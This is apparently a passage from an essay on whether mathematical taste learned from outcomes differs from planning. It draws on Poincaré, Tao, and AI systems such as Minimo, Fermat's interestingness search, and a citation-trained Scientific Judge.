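| Responding when the result loses its worth | Sensitivity | No | No, unless the search receives the change |
| Being about the wider world | Content | No | No |

The network satisfies only the definitions of valuing that depend on what its scores represent, and a forecaster with no stake in the result could satisfy those too. For the whole prover, the easiest verdict to change is the one on whether it responds when a proof loses its worth. If the designers programmed the search to treat worthless proofs as failures, it would look for another proof after finding one, even though the network's scores stayed the same.

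## Mathematical taste learned from outcomes

A prover's value function ranks ways of proving a theorem that someone else chose. Mathematicians also have to choose the theorem, and much of what they call taste concerns this choice. A verifier can't help them choose, because it only checks whether a proof is valid, and dull theorems have valid proofs too. A program that learns which questions are worth asking must therefore train on some other outcome, such as how hard the proof was or how often other researchers cited the work.

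### Taste as mathematicians describe it

In his essay *L'Invention Mathématique*, Henri Poincaré argues that creating mathematics means choosing among new combinations of known objects, since anyone could combine them and most of the infinitely many combinations would be of no interest. In a passage from *The Foundations of Science* reprinted by The Marginalian (2012), he writes that useless combinations hardly ever come to the inventor's mind, as if the inventor were an examiner who saw only candidates who had already passed an earlier exam. According to Seymour Papert's *The Mathematical Unconscious* (1978), Poincaré believed that an aesthetic sense, more than logic, distinguishes the mathematical mind, and that this sense is innate.

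GPT-f has something like this earlier exam, since its value function ranks only goals that the policy's tactics produce. Poincaré's taste is therefore at least as close to a policy as to a value function. If he was right that this taste is innate, mathematicians don't learn it from the results of their own work.

Terence Tao's *What is good mathematics?* lists more than twenty qualities that can make mathematics good. One is taste, which he illustrates with a research goal that is interesting in itself and affects important topics. He lists vision, such as a long-range programme of conjectures, as a separate quality. Tao sees no obvious way to rank all good mathematics in a single order, partly because a field may need new problems at one stage and a unifying theory at another.

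One of Tao's examples of taste starts with a theorem of van der Waerden. If every whole number is given one of finitely many colours, some colour contains evenly spaced sequences of any length, such as 5, 11, 17. The proof gave extremely poor estimates of how far one has to count to find such a sequence. Tao credits Paul Erdős and Pál Turán with good taste for pursuing better estimates. This led them to several stronger conjectures, one of which Endre Szemerédi later proved. His proof didn't improve the estimates, because it relied on van der Waerden's theorem, but it included a lemma about large graphs that has had a huge number of unexpected applications.

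The question proved valuable, though not in the way that first made it attractive. Erdős and Turán could hardly have chosen it because they foresaw those applications. Tao calls their choice good taste with knowledge of what followed, and he notes that many of the qualities on his list are hard to measure precisely except in hindsight.

### Theorems at the edge of a prover's ability

The simplest programs that choose questions follow a fixed rule. NanoProof trains on 96,967 statements that software translated into Lean, and a rule called the matchmaker selects which to attempt next. After a set number of attempts at a theorem, the matchmaker becomes less likely to select it if the prover has proved it several times in a row or has never proved it. The prover therefore mostly attempts theorems that it proves only some of the time. Kripner and Straka took this part of the rule from AlphaProof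 and added a lower weight for theorems that already have a one-tactic proof, since no shorter proof exists.

The matchmaker records the prover's results on each theorem but learns nothing general from them, so it can't rate a statement that the prover hasn't attempted. Its designers made it favor moderately hard theorems because such theorems are useful for training.

In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Poesia, Broman and colleagues trained a program called Minimo to write its own conjectures. Minimo starts with a randomly initialized network and the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. In each of five rounds, it writes 200 conjectures and tries to prove each one with a search of 1,000 expansions. It measures the difficulty of a proved conjecture by how improbable the proof was under its current policy. It labels the hardest tenth "hard",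 the easiest half "trivial" and the rest "easy". The network learns to write conjectures that match a given label, so the program can then prompt it for hard ones.

At first, Minimo could prove only 10–20% of its conjectures, so Poesia and colleagues also trained it on examples from failed searches. A search that fails to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, which gives Minimo a true statement, its proof and its difficulty. Without these examples, Minimo ended up proving only easy conjectures. With them, its average proof in group theory grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and its longest from 4 to 9. It also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and an introductory Lean game, neither of which it had trained on.

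However, difficulty is a poor measure of how interesting a conjecture is. The group-theory conjecture with the nine-step proof was that, for any element g, if e = (g⁻¹)² then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the identity element. After one substitution, both sides are just the identity multiplied by itself. The conjecture still fits what Minimo was trained to produce, which is statements that are provable and hard for the current prover. Poesia and colleagues explain that Minimo can't add lemmas or definitions to its library, so it mostly makes conjectures harder by making them longer.

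Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, discuss a similar problem with rewarding a program each time it reaches a new state. Such rewards work well for learning to solve a maze, but in mathematics only some new states are interesting. They consider whether all such internal rewards ultimately derive from external ones, which seems reasonable to them for problems from science or practical applications.

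### Interestingness selected by later discoveries

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) used an external reward to select a measure of interestingness. Their environment, Fermat, starts with a few concepts and applies rules that produce new definitions and conjectures. For example, one rule turns "y is x times z" into "there is a z such that y is x times z", which means x divides y. A short Python program gives each concept an interestingness score, and a policy uses the scores to choose what to build on next.

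The score is local, since the policy looks at it one step at a time, but Tsoukalas and colleagues choose the scoring program by its long-run results. They look for

I* = arg max over I of E[Σ γᵗ Rₜ]

I is a scoring program, and Rₜ is 1 if step t produces a concept or theorem from a fixed list and 0 otherwise. E averages over runs of the policy that uses I, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. For number theory, the list has 180 entries from an introductory textbook. A language model writes variations on the best programs so far, and the computer tests each variation by using it to guide several 60-second runs.

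When the runs started from basic arithmetic, choosing actions at random found 4.4 entries on average. The best hand-written measure, which favours concepts built in few steps, found 8.6. Programs that GPT-4o wrote without further selection averaged 6.5. After 64 rounds of variation and selection, the best programs found 22 to 24, depending on the method. Selection by results thus produced more useful scores than GPT-4o's first guesses. But Tsoukalas and colleagues used the same list to select and evaluate the programs, so the gain may not carry over to mathematics outside that list.

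Even the best programs kept rating equality highly, which helps at the start but later led the policy to produce redundant or empty statements. The program must also discover certain concepts, such as primality, before it can develop much of the rest of the theory. By the time it found primality, it had usually generated so many other concepts that it rarely did anything useful with primality.

### Learning from other researchers' choices

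Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained language models on citations. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, each matching two papers from the same field and year, one with significantly more citations than the other. Their model, Scientific Judge, reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. The training reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

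In tests, the judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, and has to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows results for the 30-billion-parameter version.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All fields | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Mathematics | 79.9% | 89.7% |
| Mathematics, papers from 2025 | 77.9% | 86.5% |
| Mathematics, trained only on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |
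| Peer-review scores instead of citations | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention instead of citations | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Some of the improvement may come from answering more consistently. A much smaller model rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, and its first score could be that low only if it often changed its answer when the order changed. Still, the results on 2025 papers and in fields the judge wasn't trained on show that it learned more than which papers were popular.

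Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. The model writes several ideas in response to the same paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. After training, a panel of three other language models preferred the model's ideas to those of the original model 81.5% of the time. But the figure was already 73.0% when the judge used in training was itself untrained. The panel judged only how promising the ideas looked, and nobody carried them out to see whether they would succeed. *TIGER* (2026) and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) address the taste of individual researchers.

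*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) studies three kinds of mathlib theorem that mathematicians single out: those that contributors list as main results, those that appear on curated lists and those that have names. A simple weighted sum of measurable features ranks a main result above an ordinary theorem from the same subfield 78% of the time, and a listed or named theorem 83% of the time. Theorems score higher if their proofs are long relative to their statements and draw on a deep chain of results from several subfields. One shared set of weights keeps at least 91% of the predictive signal for each of the three kinds. Giving each subfield its own weights didn't improve the predictions, although Tao expected fields to value different qualities. Individual authors have small but stable preferences.

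### The collapse argument

These programs make it harder to say how taste differs from planning. One can argue that the difference disappears once taste comes from results:

1. Planning ranks options by their predicted results.
2. Training on results gives taste a score that approximates this ranking.
3. So taste learned from results and planning by results don't differ.

*Learning Interestingness* nearly states step 2 in its setup. The policy acts on a quick local score, and selection keeps whichever score leads to the most discoveries over a whole run.

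The conclusion could mean that taste and planning have the same origin, that they give the same ranking, or that they have the same control over behaviour. Each claim needs different evidence.

### Same origin

The most modest claim is that mathematical taste originates in outcomes. This holds for the interestingness programs, since Tsoukalas and colleagues kept those that had led to discoveries, and for Minimo's difficulty estimates, which come from its own proofs. It holds less well for Gangloff's weights, because he fitted them to other people's selections. Contributors may rely on taste when they list a theorem as a main result, so the weights may copy their taste and reflect outcomes only indirectly. The claim fails for the matchmaker, whose designers wrote its preference by hand, and for Poincaré's innate sense.

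A planner and a score can also learn different things from the same experience, as the rat's look-ahead and caching systems can, and only what the planner learned is useful when the goal changes.

It also matters which outcomes the training used. Citations are an outcome of publishing a paper, but they reflect how other researchers responded to it, which can differ from its mathematical worth. A score trained on citations is shaped by what gets papers cited, as a plan to be cited would be, but not necessarily by what improves mathematics.

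### Same ranking

A quick judgement can match a ranking by outcomes fairly well when the gaps are large. Tong and colleagues' judge gets nearly nine in ten mathematics pairs right, but they chose pairs with clearly different citation counts. Gangloff tried to predict which results within a single paper later papers would cite, which is a finer comparison. His features ranked a cited result above an uncited one from the same paper only 57% of the time, and an untrained language model scored 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

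The quick scores that Gangloff tested failed more clearly on definitions. For theorems, adding information about later use hardly changed the predictions, so a program can estimate a theorem's interest as soon as somebody proves it. For definitions, features available at the time of writing picked out the ones that contributors list as main definitions 61% of the time, compared with 68% for measures of later use. A definition's form also didn't predict how much others would use it. People seem to value definitions for what they make possible, and the quick scores couldn't rank them by that in advance.

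Changing the time horizon can reverse a ranking of conjectures even if every prediction is right. Suppose a mathematician is choosing between conjecture A, which would slightly improve a well-known inequality, and conjecture B, which would connect two fields and start a ten-year programme of research. The table gives invented figures for how many citations a paper on each would receive on average.

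| | Years 1–2 | Years 3–4 | Years 5–10 | Total after 2 years | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 a year | 4 a year | 1 a year | 20 | 34 |
| B | 2 a year | 4 a year | 9 a year | 4 | 66 |

After two years, A has 20 citations and B has 4. The totals are equal after six years, and after ten B has nearly twice as many as A. Taste trained on two-year counts would favour A, and so would a planner who looked only two years ahead. Someone planning the whole programme would choose B. The choice in this example therefore depends on the horizon, not on whether the judgement is quick or explicit.

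Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over an unlimited future, but their labels use only the citations papers have received so far. The two papers in a pair have had the same time to collect citations, but older pairs have had much longer than newer ones, so the judge doesn't learn to predict citations over any single period. The 2025 papers in the test had less than two years to collect them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential only later, and suggest modelling how citations change over time.

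Waiting longer before counting citations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the labels record only which paper has more. Suppose B's average of 9 citations a year in years 5–10 comes from a one-in-three chance that the programme succeeds and brings 27 a year, and a two-in-three chance that it brings none. After ten years, B then has either 174 citations or 12, with an average of 66. A's 34 is still higher two times out of three, so a judge rewarded for picking the more cited paper should choose A at either horizon. To favour B, it would also have to learn from the size of the difference.

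A field's approval of work can also differ from the work's worth. Tao describes an imaginary field in which people generalize and refine results for their own sake while the subject drifts. The field is busy in the short term but risks losing its relevance. Its papers could cite one another heavily for years, and a judge trained on those citations would rate similar papers highly. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao warned that the use of generative AI in mathematics is particularly vulnerable to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being useful once people make it a target. Gangloff quotes the warning in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026). Training Scientific Thinker to win a citation judge's comparisons makes the judge's ratings a target in this way.

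### Same control of behaviour

Even if taste and planning lead to the same choice today, they may lead to different ones when the goal changes. Suppose the mathematician who preferred A now has to verify cryptographic software, and wants whichever conjecture would help to prove it secure. By planning, she can work out which statements the security proof needs and rerank the conjectures. If she relies on taste trained on citations, she will still prefer A, much as a cached value stays the same after an outcome is no longer valuable.

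The programs differ in how much their designers can redirect them without retraining. Minimo receives the difficulty label as input, so its designers can switch immediately from requesting hard conjectures to requesting easy ones. They can't request useful ones, because no label records usefulness. In Fermat, replacing the interestingness program changes what the policy does at the next step. Scientific Thinker's judge affects the model only during training, so replacing the judge afterwards would have no effect until the designers retrained the model.

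Scientific Judge is harder to classify because it is a language model that writes out its reasoning about a paper's topic and long-term impact before it answers. Its designers could ask it which paper would help to verify the software. It might then reason about the new goal, or it might still favour papers that look highly cited. Its good results on review scores and online attention don't show which it would do, because papers that do well on one measure often do well on the others, so a judge that always predicted citations could score highly on all three. A better test would use only pairs of papers that the measures rank differently, such as one with excellent reviews and few citations and another with poor reviews and many citations.

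So the claim about control holds only while the goal stays close to the one the score was trained for. The collapse argument requires a broader claim, because people usually distinguish planning from habit by what happens when circumstances change.

### Planners rely on taste too

A defender of the argument can reply that this compares taste with an ideal planner that has never existed. Real planners also stop looking ahead at some point and rely on learned judgement, as NanoProof does and as the people in Keramati and colleagues' experiment seemed to. A mathematician planning a ten-year programme thinks only a few results ahead and then judges that the work beyond them looks promising. If Poincaré is right, her plan also begins with taste, because she can compare only the conjectures that occurred to her.

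The reply is correct about how planning works, but even a short look ahead can change the ranking. Suppose the mathematician still has only the two-year taste from the example, but also applies it to the work that would follow each project. A would lead to one more refinement, which she expects to get 10 citations in its first two years, so A and the refinement are worth 20 + 10 = 30. If B's programme succeeds, it will open up ten problems, and she expects about 9 citations for work on each. With a one-in-three chance of success, these add an expected 90 / 3 = 30, so B is worth 4 + 30 = 34. She now prefers B, although her taste hasn't changed.

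Looking ahead corrected for the short horizon here, but it can't correct a flaw in what the taste measures. Both totals are citation counts, so if the wrong work gets more citations, looking more steps ahead only predicts approval further into the future. To avoid this, she would have to judge the later results by something else, such as whether they answer a question she cares about.

Explicit look-ahead is also less reliable for choosing questions than for choosing proof steps. A prover can run a tactic and see exactly which goals remain, but a mathematician can't check in advance which problems a conjecture will lead to. Her estimate of ten problems itself depends on her taste. Someone listing the consequences of Erdős and Turán's question in advance would almost certainly have left out Szemerédi's lemma about graphs, which became one of the most useful.
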